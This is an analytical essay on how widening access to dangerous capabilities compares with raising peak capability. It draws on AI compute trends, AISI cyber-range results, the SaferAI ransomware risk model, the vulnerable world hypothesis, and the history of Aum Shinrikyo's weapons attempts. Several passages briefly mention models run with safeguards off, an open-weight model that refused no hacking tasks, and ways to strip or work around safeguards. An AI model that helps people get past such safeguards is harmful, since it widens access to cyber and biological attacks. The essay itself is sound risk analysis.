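# How wider access to a dangerous capability changes total risk

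## What is the difference between widening access and raising the peak?

A capability is the ability to bring about a given kind of outcome, such as breaking into a protected computer network or growing a pathogen. A dangerous capability can become more dangerous if the best-equipped people who have it learn to do more damage with it, or if more people gain it. Researchers in AI governance and biosecurity study both changes, partly because cheaper computing and better AI tend to cause both at once, and partly because a measure that restrains ten expert laboratories may not restrain a million amateurs.

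Suppose that only ten laboratories in the world can break into a mid-sized company's network. In one future, those ten learn to shut down a national power grid, and nobody else gains any new ability. In another, the laboratories' abilities stay the same, but a million people learn to break into the company's network.

The power-grid future raises *peak capability*, the most harm that the best-equipped user could do with a capability (sometimes called the ceiling). The million-person future leaves the peak unchanged and widens *access*, which is how many people could use the capability, given the money, skill, time and permission it takes. *Aggregate risk* is the expected harm from everyone who holds the capability, including the chance of very large events. It can rise in either future, and which is worse depends partly on whether people would use the capability to do harm. It may be that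 no laboratory would ever attack the grid, or that almost nobody among the million wants to break into anything.

Capability and risk need separate words. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call an AI model's capability an imperfect proxy for risk, which depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Raising the peak mainly increases how bad the worst harm could be, while widening access mainly increases the chance that somebody causes harm at all.

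### One curve, two effects

The standard account of how widening access relates to raising the peak comes from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Pilz and colleagues adapted it from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which examines what happens when AI developers need less data. They examined what happens when developers need less money.

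Start with an actor (a person, group or state that could use the capability) who has *i* dollars to spend on training an AI model. Chips turn those dollars into a number of computing operations, *b* = *h*(*i*), where *h* describes how much computing a dollar buys. Training algorithms then turn the operations into performance, *p* = *a*(*b*). Put one function inside the other and performance depends on spending alone:

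*p* = *f*(*i*), where *f*(*i*) = *a*(*h*(*i*)).

Performance here means something measurable, like the error rate on a test. A capability is something the AI model can do in the world. The simplifying assumption is that a capability appears once performance passes some threshold.

As chips get cheaper and algorithms get better each year, the spending needed to reach a given level of performance falls (the *access effect*), and the performance that a given budget buys rises (the *performance effect*). On a graph of performance against spending, both effects are the same movement of one curve, which can be read as a shift to the left or a shift upward. Both come from the same progress, which makes chips cheaper for everybody, including the people who were already ahead.

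Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. It also notes that Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost at launch in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. The newer chip raises what the richest buyers can do and cuts the price of each operation about 37-fold.

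In a hypothetical example, a laboratory spends $100 million, a company $1 million and a hobbyist $1,000. Each actor's performance is the base-10 logarithm of the product of its spending and efficiency, so every tenfold gain in efficiency adds one point. Reaching capability X takes 9 points, and reaching a more dangerous capability, Y, takes 11.

| Efficiency | Laboratory | Company | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|
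| At the start | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 times better | 9 (has X) | 7 | 4 |
| 1,000 times better | 11 (has X and Y) | 9 (has X) | 6 |
| 1,000,000 times better | 14 (has X and Y) | 12 (has X and Y) | 9 (has X) |

The laboratory gets X first only because it is furthest along the same curve. By the time the company has X, the laboratory has Y. The hobbyist eventually gets X too, but is still five points behind the laboratory in every row. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between the leader discovering a capability and everyone else reaching it the critical period, and they stress that it ends even if the leader never shares its AI model.

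Large investors usually come first, but not always, because some dangerous tools need little computing power. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power that went into GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could matter for biological weapons. A developer may also discover that its AI model has a dangerous capability only after the public has the model.

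### What a ceiling changes

Nothing in the table so far matches the million-person future, because the laboratory's score keeps rising. The peak stays fixed if we add a ceiling, so that no score above 11 makes any practical difference. The laboratory's score then stops at 11 in the third row, the company reaches 11 in the fourth, and the hobbyist reaches it once efficiency has improved 100-million-fold. The access effect continues as before, but the performance effect stops at the ceiling.

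Pilz and colleagues cite handwritten digit recognition as a real example of a performance ceiling. Classifiers passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress hardly matters. Pilz and colleagues also describe practical ceilings, where performance keeps improving but usefulness does not. Some harmful capabilities probably have practical ceilings. For example, once a tool can reliably get into a given network, a better tool provides no additional access.

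Diminishing returns could have almost the same effect as a ceiling. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a leading developer, whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year, with someone whose budget stays at $1,000. Both benefit from the same progress in chips (1.4-fold a year) and algorithms (2.8-fold). The leader's advantage, measured as the difference in error when predicting text, grows at first, then shrinks because each further unit of computing removes less error than the last and some error is irreducible. Under the main assumptions, the advantage peaks a little over three years after the small budget was state of the art. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their argument concerns AI models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and that it may fail for models that learn by trial and error, or in contests where a tiny edge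 decides who wins.

Hacking is such a contest, and its peak capability was still rising in late 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, got through the institute's hardest range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A week later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi did about as well on three other ranges as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning that its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, has published its parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. The first report therefore describes a higher peak, and the second describes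 wider access to a somewhat lower level of capability.

### Where the simple account gives way

The three-actor story assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from progress, and that actors can use only what they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues themselves relax these assumptions.

Training budgets have grown. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. Such spending growth adds to the capability that leading developers gain from efficiency, and so widens their lead.

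It is even more doubtful that algorithmic progress benefits everyone equally. By an earlier estimate, algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain by removing innovations from a small AI model and measuring how much extra computing it then needed. They could account for less than a factor of 10, and innovations they took from other studies added less than another factor of 10. They conclude that most of the remainder came from changes that help more when more computing is available, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessor at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. If that pattern holds,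 the hobbyist in the table gained much less from a decade of progress than the laboratory did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this bias toward large scale as conclusively shown. That seems too strong, because the largest model in those experiments had only 29 million parameters and the rest is extrapolation.

Some evidence points the other way. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. The computing needed to reach one modest test score fell 50-fold among major developers, and close to 8,000-fold when small developers were included. The two findings are probably compatible, because Gundlach and colleagues tested designs and training recipes, whereas Mertens and colleagues counted everything that makes a small AI model better,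 including good data and lessons from a larger "teacher" model. Small actors may have gained a great deal, partly by building on the leaders' work.

At the frontier, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues found that more computing explained 80–90% of performance. The peak has therefore risen mostly with spending, while efficiency has done more to lower the cost of existing capabilities. This makes the two effects less closely linked. If spending on computing stalled, the peak would probably rise more slowly, but access to capabilities below it could keep widening.

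### The same distinction in biology

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) argued that language models would mainly lower barriers, because they explain existing knowledge and help with laboratory work. Biological design tools, which learn from biological data and propose new proteins or other agents, would mainly raise the peak for sophisticated groups. Sandbrink sketched this as a curve of capability across every actor in the world. Language models raise capability across the curve but leave the peak about the same, while design tools raise the peak. Together, they put a higher peak within reach of many individuals.

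Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked with sarin in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons but failed, even though a virologist with a doctorate led the work. Sandbrink attributes the failure partly to gaps in basic understanding and partly to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that written protocols leave out. Better advice might have closed some of those gaps without adding anything to what the best state programmes could do.

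Three years later, the distinction between the two effects still holds, but each kind of tool can no longer be matched to just one effect. Researchers at RAND observed in June 2026 that biological tools generally take specialist expertise to operate, and that AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with other software, may erode this barrier. Non-experts could then use tools that once extended what experts could do. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists both effects under the same combination of agents and tools. Lowering barriers "primarily expands who can access existing biological capabilities", while raising the ceiling means new or substantially enhanced capabilities, even for sophisticated actors. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) calls these effects "risk from diffusion" and "risk from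 amplification", respectively.

### How access widens

Pilz and colleagues modelled the route of cost, which includes the cost of both training an AI model and running it. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on AISI's simulated networks cost about $42, as Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

A lack of skill can limit access more than a lack of money. To use an advanced biological tool, a person has to choose the right one, prepare its inputs, write scripts and interpret the output. An AI agent that does these tasks widens access even if it contributes nothing to biology, as the Frontier Model Forum explicitly notes.

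Open release of an AI model's parameters lets actors use a model they did not train, contrary to the assumption that they can use only what they train. Falling costs widen access gradually, starting with the richest actors, whereas open release gives access to everyone with suitable hardware on the same day. It need not raise the peak, because the developer already had the capability. A company that offers its model only as an online service can monitor users and cut them off, but it cannot do so after publishing the parameters, and nobody can recall the copies. Theft of the parameters has a similar effect for whoever ends up with them.

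Access also depends on permission. Many people have the money and skill to use an AI model that refuses to help them, and removing the refusals gives them access without improving the model. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. Testers of Kimi K3.1 Pro did not have to, because it refused none of their hacking tasks. The Forum worries about subtler workarounds, in which agents rebuild the functions of restricted biological tools from published papers, or further training restores knowledge that developers had filtered out.

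The last route is the spread of an idea. Al-Qaeda took an interest in chemical and biological weapons after Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack, but by Sandbrink's account it made a serious attempt to obtain anthrax only after US officials had spoken publicly about the risk of bioterrorism. Materials had not become cheaper or techniques easier to use. Spreading an idea this way adds people who try rather than people who could succeed, unless they had lacked only the knowledge that a method exists, or of which method is worth the effort.

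The difference between one person's peak and the world's peak complicates all of these routes. If a million people who could break into nothing last year can break into a mid-sized company this year, nearly everyone's peak has risen, but the world's peak, which belongs to the ten laboratories, has not changed. The statement that an AI model "increases what users can do" is therefore true whether the model widens access or raises the peak, and it is informative only if one knows which users it helps and what the best-equipped could already do. The same model can give a novice (an actor without specialist training) enormous uplift, meaning improvement over what existing tools allow, and give the best laboratory none.

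## Does risk simply multiply with the number of people who can act?

Expected harm grows in proportion to the number of people who can act, provided that newcomers resemble the people who already had the capability and nothing else changes. If a thousand times as many people can act, they cause a thousand times as much harm on average. The chance that at least one attack succeeds grows more slowly, because it cannot pass 100%. The worst attack that happens usually gets bigger too, even if the most harm a single attack could do stays the same. In practice, something else nearly always changes, and it can make harm grow faster or slower than the number of people.

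### The formula

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, treat risk as likelihood combined with severity, much as Raman and colleagues do. Access enters the calculation once we split the likelihood into parts:

expected harm per year = *N* × *a* × *s* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of people who can act, *a* is the number of attempts each makes per year, *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm per success. Wider access raises *N*, while a higher peak mainly raises *h*. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same four factors for cybercrime.

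Risk estimates can easily omit *N*. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) estimates the risk from a notional biological attack using data from an OpenAI experiment. Fifty people in the experiment answered questions about the stages of such an attack using only the internet, and fifty others also had a chatbot. Walsh treated their accuracy scores as chances of success, multiplied them across five steps, and assumed 100,000 deaths if every step worked. This gave 500 expected deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it, although OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference between the groups. These figures are *s* × *h* for a single attempt. If the chatbot also tripled the number of people who tried, the fair comparison would be 500 deaths against 5,100.

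### Expected attacks and the chance of at least one

Suppose that every 100,000 people able to act make one attempt a year between them, and that 1% of attempts succeed. Each person then has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a successful attack in any given year. Over ten years:

| People able to act | Expected attempts | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
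| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*N* × *t*), where *q* is the yearly chance per person (*a* × *s*) and *t* is the number of years. While successes are rare, this is almost the same as the expected number of successes. Once a success becomes likely, it grows more slowly than the expected number. Going from 1,000 people to a million raises the expected number 1,000-fold and the chance of at least one success about 630-fold. Another tenfold increase in people raises the expected number tenfold, but the chance of at least one success by only a little more than half.

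Which column matters depends on the harm. Every successful bank fraud adds to the losses, so for fraud the expected number of successes matters. If a single success would end civilisation, the probability of at least one success matters, because a second could add no further harm.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applies the same formula to that extreme case. If a civilisation contains *E* entities able to destroy it, each with a yearly chance *P* of doing so, its median survival time is roughly 0.7 / (*E* × *P*) years. As a stand-in for *E*, Sotos counted the people who had written at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000.

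*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives each of those people a one-in-a-million chance per year, which makes the median survival time 3.8 years. It then considers the objection that an attacker would need staff and equipment as well as knowledge. If only 2,755 entities are capable, and the chance for each stays the same, the median rises to 251 years.

I would not treat either number as a forecast.

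The one-in-a-million chance is an assumption, and the 180,000 are people who might be able to exploit a technique that nobody has yet described. The comparison still shows how much the result depends on who counts as able to act. Sotos also calculates that a median of 600 years would fall to about 190 if the number of capable entities grew by 1% a year.

### How the worst attack can grow under a fixed peak

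The largest attack that happens is usually much smaller than the largest possible one, because few attacks go as well as they could. More attacks make an extreme outcome more likely, even though the range of possible outcomes stays the same.

How much the largest attack grows with the number of attacks depends on how widely outcomes vary. Suppose harms follow a power law with exponent 1.5, so the chance that an attack is at least *x* times the smallest size is *x*^(−1.5). The largest of *n* attacks is typically about the size that one attack in *n* exceeds. Setting *x*^(−1.5) equal to 1/*n* gives *x* = *n*^(2/3). With 1,000 times as many attacks, the largest is typically 1,000^(2/3) = 100 times larger.

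*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the same rule in general form. It uses the exponent of the distribution's density, which is one higher than the exponent used here, so its 2.5 corresponds to the 1.5 above.

That value is realistic for at least one kind of harm. Clauset (2009), in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, reports a density exponent of 2.4 ± 0.2 for the more severe terrorist attacks and presents a model that predicts 2.5. Across the reported range, 1,000 times as many attacks would make the largest one roughly 75 to 320 times as large. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007) found that small and large attacks fit a single distribution. If so, a rise in ordinary attacks also brings more very large ones, even if terrorists' capabilities don't change.

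*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) cites an estimate of 23% for the chance of at least one attack as deadly as 9/11 between 1968 and 2006. The estimate comes from a report commissioned by the US Department of Defense. By a rough calculation, ten times as many attacks of the same kind would have raised that chance to about 93%.

The maximum possible attack size eventually stops this growth. If that maximum is 50 times the size of the smallest attack, the typical largest attack reaches it after about 350 attacks (50^1.5). Further attacks add more events near the maximum, but none above it. *Formalization of the generalized Pareto principle and structural typicality of the 20/80-rule* (2026) calls such capped distributions truncated power laws.

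None of this adds to the expected harm, because the average, *h*, already includes the rare large attacks. But it means a record-breaking attack is weak evidence of a higher peak, because wider access alone would keep producing new records for some time.

### Four assumptions that rarely hold

The formula gives strictly proportional growth only if people are equal, attempts are independent, success rates are fixed and targets never run out.

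In the worked example, a million people, all equally likely to try, make a total of ten attempts a year. The total would be the same if ten people each tried once a year and the other 999,990 never did. If those ten are scattered at random, a group of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of including any of them. Widening access from 1,000 people to a million would then usually take the number of attackers from zero to ten. The average across many such cases would still rise 1,000-fold, but no individual case would show a 1,000-fold increase.

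The average risk per person can also change as access widens. Total risk grows more slowly than the number of people with access if newcomers are less skilled or less inclined to do harm than the first holders, and faster if only the first holders were vetted. Sotos gives the extreme example of someone who acquires the skills specifically to end civilisation, and who therefore adds more risk than any number of harmless experts.

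People's chances of success are not independent when many of them rely on the same tool. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a new tool works for nobody, and a 10% chance that it works in one attempt out of ten. The average success rate is still 1%, and a million people can still expect one success in ten years. But the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to about 10%, and if the tool does work, around ten attacks succeed.

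Differences in *P* between entities make survival less likely, but uncertainty about *P* that all entities share makes it more likely. Sotos wrongly claims that any spread in *P* around its mean makes survival less likely. Attackers can also influence one another directly, such as by copying a successful attack, which makes attacks bunch together more.

The success rate also changes as more people try. Defenders can learn from each attempt, and once they have fixed a flaw, later attackers may fail to exploit it. Risk then grows more slowly than the number of attackers, though this effect can take a long time. Murray and colleagues cite British government findings that criminals usually have a working attack within a week of a software fix coming out, while around 10% of devices may still lack the fix four months later. The success rate could instead rise with the number of attackers if they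 share methods that work, or if defenders have more incidents than they can handle.

The supply of targets matters most where attackers compete for the same victims. Cormac Herley and Dinei Florencio of Microsoft Research studied phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords, well before language models could write the messages. Their paper, *A Profitless Endeavor*, compares phishing to overgrazing on common land. Anyone can start phishing, but the pool of victims recovers only slowly, so each new phisher reduces what the others can take. People keep joining until the average phisher earns no more than he could by doing something else.

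Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job* reports an estimate by Herley and a colleague that phishers earned hundreds of dollars a year, not thousands. Herley told the outlet that more automation lowers both the barrier to entry and the return. If so, a thousand times as many phishers would steal far less than a thousand times as much, and the poor pay would deter some people from phishing.

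However, wider access can put new targets at risk. An expert may ignore victims too small to be worth the effort, while a novice with a cheap tool may attack them.

### A quantitative model of AI-assisted cybercrime

Murray and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation SaferAI, published their cyber model in December 2025. It covers nine scenarios, from phishing by a lone amateur to espionage by a leading state. For each, they estimated the number of actors, the attempts per actor per year, the chance of success and the damage per success, first without AI and then with it. They broke the chance of success into steps such as getting in, gaining administrator rights and moving through the network, all of which the attacker must complete.

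Their most detailed scenario concerns ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The attackers are ten-person groups that rent their software from larger gangs, and the victims are firms with annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million. Without AI, the calculation is:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The inputs are rough. To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues assumed that there were 700 affiliates, the criminals who rent ransomware, and that about 200 of these were groups of the right size. They then kept only those that attacked suitable firms, both stole and encrypted data, and broke in through a software flaw. That left about ten, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. They estimated a team's yearly attempts at 150 from the hours it could work, 350 from past successes and 400 from the income it would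 need, and settled on 200.

Most of what victims lose does not go to the criminals. The average ransom is only $165,000 per successful attack, because about 70% of victims refuse to pay, while recovery costs about $650,000. These groups together make 2,000 attempts a year, and there are tens of millions of small and medium-sized firms to target, so the overgrazing that limits phishing would set in much later here.

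Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular hacking tasks from two standard tests, Cybench and BountyBench. The experts gave estimates separately, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. Because this took so long, they covered only the ransomware scenario. For all nine scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced estimates while playing five different kinds of security specialist. A simulation then drew repeatedly from the estimates to produce a range for total damage.

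With the best AI of late 2025, risk was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose further with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the tests. No single factor drove the increase in every scenario. The number of attacks grew most in amateur phishing and small-scale data theft, which need the least money and organisation. Risk fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's estimate that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its tendency to give overly narrow ranges.

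For the main ransomware scenario, the language model's estimate of the most likely number of groups rose from the baseline of 10 to about 12 with the AI of late 2025, and to about 18 with the hypothetical AI. Attempts per group rose from 200 to about 215 and then 250. The most likely total damage was $103 million a year with the AI of late 2025 and $196 million with the hypothetical AI, but the ranges were very wide. With the hypothetical AI, the 5th percentile was $30 million and the 95th was $2.9 billion.

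The human experts expected much larger increases in total damage than the language model did, in some cases more than ten times larger. They mostly agreed with the model about the chances of success but disagreed about quantities, including the number of actors, so the factor that matters most for wider access is among the least certain. AI models have improved a great deal since these estimates were made, so the estimates for the hypothetical AI are probably the better guide now.

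Several of the human experts doubted that AI would bring in many new ransomware groups, because the hardest barrier to entry is not technical. A would-be affiliate has to be accepted by a gang, and LockBit, once the most active, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Victims are also more likely to pay a group whose name they recognise as a credible threat. A better hacking tool doesn't provide the deposit or the reputation.

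Other experts thought that newcomers could do without a gang by using old ransomware code that is already public, especially in countries where the rule of law is weak. Someone also pointed out that existing groups could switch to this type of attack. That would raise the number of actors in the scenario without adding any new criminals, and fewer attacks elsewhere would offset some of the added harm.

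These doubts seem convincing for organised ransomware, but they do not apply to every crime. One person can redirect a company's invoice payments by email without a gang, and an attacker who only wants to destroy data does not need the victim's trust.

The model leaves out any response by defenders, which probably makes the increases too large. It may also understate the worst outcomes, because it relies on estimates of average damage per attack, which people find hard to judge when a few catastrophic cases account for much of the total. And it counts only the groups that carry out attacks, so a large increase in the number of people able to attack would not show up unless some of them did.

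The hardest case is an attack that no actor of a given type attempts today. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers targeting the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. The baseline numbers of actors and attempts are both zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero. An analyst therefore has to estimate the new number of attackers without any past attacks to base the estimate on.

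## Who gains the capability, and would they use it?

To estimate the number of future attackers, an analyst has to guess who will gain the ability to attack and how many of them will want to. Both guesses are hard for biological weapons because past attacks are too rare to be a good guide. But researchers have argued in unusual detail about who might try, and have begun to measure how much AI would help.

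### Would anybody use it?

The best-known argument that somebody would use a dangerous capability comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom begins by imagining that a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

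In this "easy nukes" history, Szilard cannot keep the secret, because he can only persuade other physicists to stop publishing by telling them why. If the US government closes the physics departments, some of the dismissed physicists work out what the danger is. Scientists abroad discover it anyway. Governments can confiscate batteries and ban glassmaking, but only after attackers have destroyed many cities.

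The argument needs a premise about technology, one about motives and one about policing.

For wider access to threaten civilisation, the technology has to let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. The easier an attack is, the less destructive it needs to be, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small bomb, most cities probably survive. If the same work lets them release a disease that kills billions, civilisation probably ends within a few years. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, no single attacker could bring down civilisation, but hundreds acting independently could, by each destroying a city.

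Bostrom assumes that some people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it, and calls them the *apocalyptic residual*. He has no count of them, but because people vary so much, he expects that in any large population a few would act out of hatred, revenge, delusion, greed or curiosity. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would mean over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He notes that malicious hackers already show many of the same motives, though far fewer people would set off a nuclear weapon than would hack a city's computers.

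One premise is that states cannot reliably catch people while they prepare to use the capability. Threats of punishment don't deter the residual, because these are people who accept the consequences.

If all three hold, the danger depends on how many people are both able and willing. If one person in a million is willing, ten able laboratory heads include 0.00001 willing people on average, and 100 million able people include 100. Bostrom contrasts this with a nuclear first strike, which only a few governments could launch. With so few actors, motives that rare would hardly matter, and the worry is incentives that would tempt an ordinary government.

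Bostrom also argues that halving the residual might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether it would take one attacker, a hundred or a hundred thousand to devastate civilisation. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the old number was enough to cause it and the new number is not, and a factor of two is a small part of a range that spans several factors of ten. The same reasoning should apply to access, though Bostrom does not say so. Once there is likely to be at least one attacker, each tenfold increase in the number of people with the capability would add roughly the same amount to the chance of devastation, whether from one million to ten million or from ten million to a hundred million.

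Bostrom regards it as an open question whether such a technology exists. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing the trend some people warn about, in which guns, germs, hacking and the like let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. The post also quotes Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's, who had plotted an index of weapons' lethality. Sandberg found that the AK-47 rifle and the nuclear bomb were about equally lethal per dollar, and he found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

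The flat trend is good evidence against the claim that small groups have been growing steadily more dangerous. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's fear that a single discovery could change the situation suddenly, because a flat trend would give no warning of that. The fact that nobody has made such a discovery by accident is not very reassuring either. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) points out that new weapons usually come from people who understand the science well enough to know where to look.

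### The chain of steps

To carry out a biological attack, someone has to form the intention, obtain an agent, produce it, release it and avoid arrest along the way, and a failure at any point ends the attempt. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson turned this into a simple model in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020).

In the model, an actor must pass *N* independent steps. The chance of passing a step depends on the actor's power, meaning roughly skill and resources. This chance follows an S-shaped curve that is close to zero for the weakest actors, then rises steeply, then levels off. Power is distributed across actors according to a power law, so there are many weak actors and very few strong ones.

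Suppose a million weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing each step, and 100 powerful actors each have a 90% chance. Every actor tries once.

| Number of steps | Expected successes by weak actors | Expected successes by powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 53 |
| 5 | 10 | 59 |
| 4 | 100 | 66 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 81 |

With six steps, a successful attack almost certainly came from a powerful actor, even though weak actors outnumber powerful ones 10,000 to one. This is Sandberg and Nelson's main result. Their second is that weak actors quickly become the more likely source as steps are removed, which happens here between five steps and four. Removing a step makes weak actors ten times as likely to succeed, but it makes little difference to powerful actors, who would probably have passed it anyway.

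A tool that helps a little with every step can have the same effect as removing steps. If weak actors' chance of success at each of the six steps rises from 10% to 20%, their expected successes rise 64-fold (2^6) and exceed those of powerful actors. If the tool doubles their chance at only one step, their expected successes only double. How much AI adds to the risk therefore depends heavily on whether it helps with every step.

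Sandberg and Nelson add that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits success the most. Suppose the chain has only two steps, and weak actors pass one of them once in ten million tries and the other once in ten. If a million weak actors each tried once, the expected number of successes would be 0.01, and making the easier step trivial would raise that only to 0.1.

In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague argues that the worst biological weapons have a step like this. In Montague's view, an agent must spread by itself and be new to the people defending against it to cause a global catastrophe. Whether a new agent spreads depends mostly on the world outside the laboratory, so an attacker has to test it and cannot work out the answer from the design. Montague considers such testing tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the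 earlier steps, and thinks that neither biotechnology nor AI makes it easier, because the attacker lacks data about the real world. Montague also describes Sandberg and Nelson as having found that weak actors pose most of the danger, which is nearly the reverse of their main result.

If that is right, only a well-resourced programme that set out to build such a weapon could succeed. Wider access to laboratory skills would then hardly change the risk of the worst outcomes. Montague concludes that governments should look for the large footprint of such a programme instead of restricting what thousands of biologists can do.

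A single step has held back a dangerous technology before. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, believed anyone with the plutonium could easily make a crude bomb. Knowledge of bomb design has spread since then, but plutonium is still scarce.

Montague's figures, however, are assertions unsupported by measurements. The argument also barely covers old diseases, which are already known to spread. Montague replies that almost any known agent is easier to find in nature than to make, that smallpox is the main exception, and that doctors would recognise smallpox and have vaccines for it. That makes extinction less likely, but an epidemic could still kill millions of people before the vaccines reached them. Many terrible attacks also would not need an agent that spreads.

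### Do motive and skill go together?

States have had both the capability to make biological weapons and the willingness to use them. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* describes a Soviet programme that developed agents more dangerous and harder to treat than those found in nature, and important work on airborne delivery in Canada, the United States and Britain. Germany targeted animals in the First World War, and Japan caused a plague epidemic in China in the Second. No state is known to have tried to build a weapon that threatened humanity as a whole, though one might someday do so as a deterrent.

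*Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, describes the cult's biological weapons programme as the most extensive known outside governments. The cult is the clearest real test of the chain model because its motive is beyond doubt. It had money, premises and trained scientists, yet when it sprayed anthrax near the Imperial Palace in Tokyo, the sprayers clogged and the strain was harmless. According to the security news site OODA Loop, the cult then switched to chemical attack because it was easier.

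Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts three sarin attacks by the cult Aum Shinrikyo within a year. In the first, a faulty sprayer contaminated the cult's own members, and the rival leader they were trying to kill survived. The second killed seven people in the town of Matsumoto, but not the three judges it was aimed at. The third, on the Tokyo underground, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500.

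Aum fits the model well. It was far more powerful than any amateur, but it failed when an attack required a long chain of steps and succeeded once it found a shorter one. Some users of an easier biological weapon would otherwise have attacked in another way, much as ransomware groups change targets, and this offsets part of the added harm.

Islamic State is a more ambiguous case. It carried out no known biological attack, but that doesn't show whether it lacked the means or the motive. Between 2014 and 2017 it held Mosul, a large city with a university, and it had oil revenue and recruits with scientific training. It made sulphur mustard, and international investigators concluded that it had fired some at the Syrian town of Marea in 2015. Biology may have been too difficult, or its leaders may have seen little use for a weapon that would have spread among their own fighters and subjects,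 when guns and car bombs worked.

The history of bioterrorism is ambiguous in the same way, since attacks would be rare whether hardly anyone could carry them out or hardly anyone wanted to. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes their rarity mostly to technological limits, and says that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they could. Aum supports this, but it is a single case.

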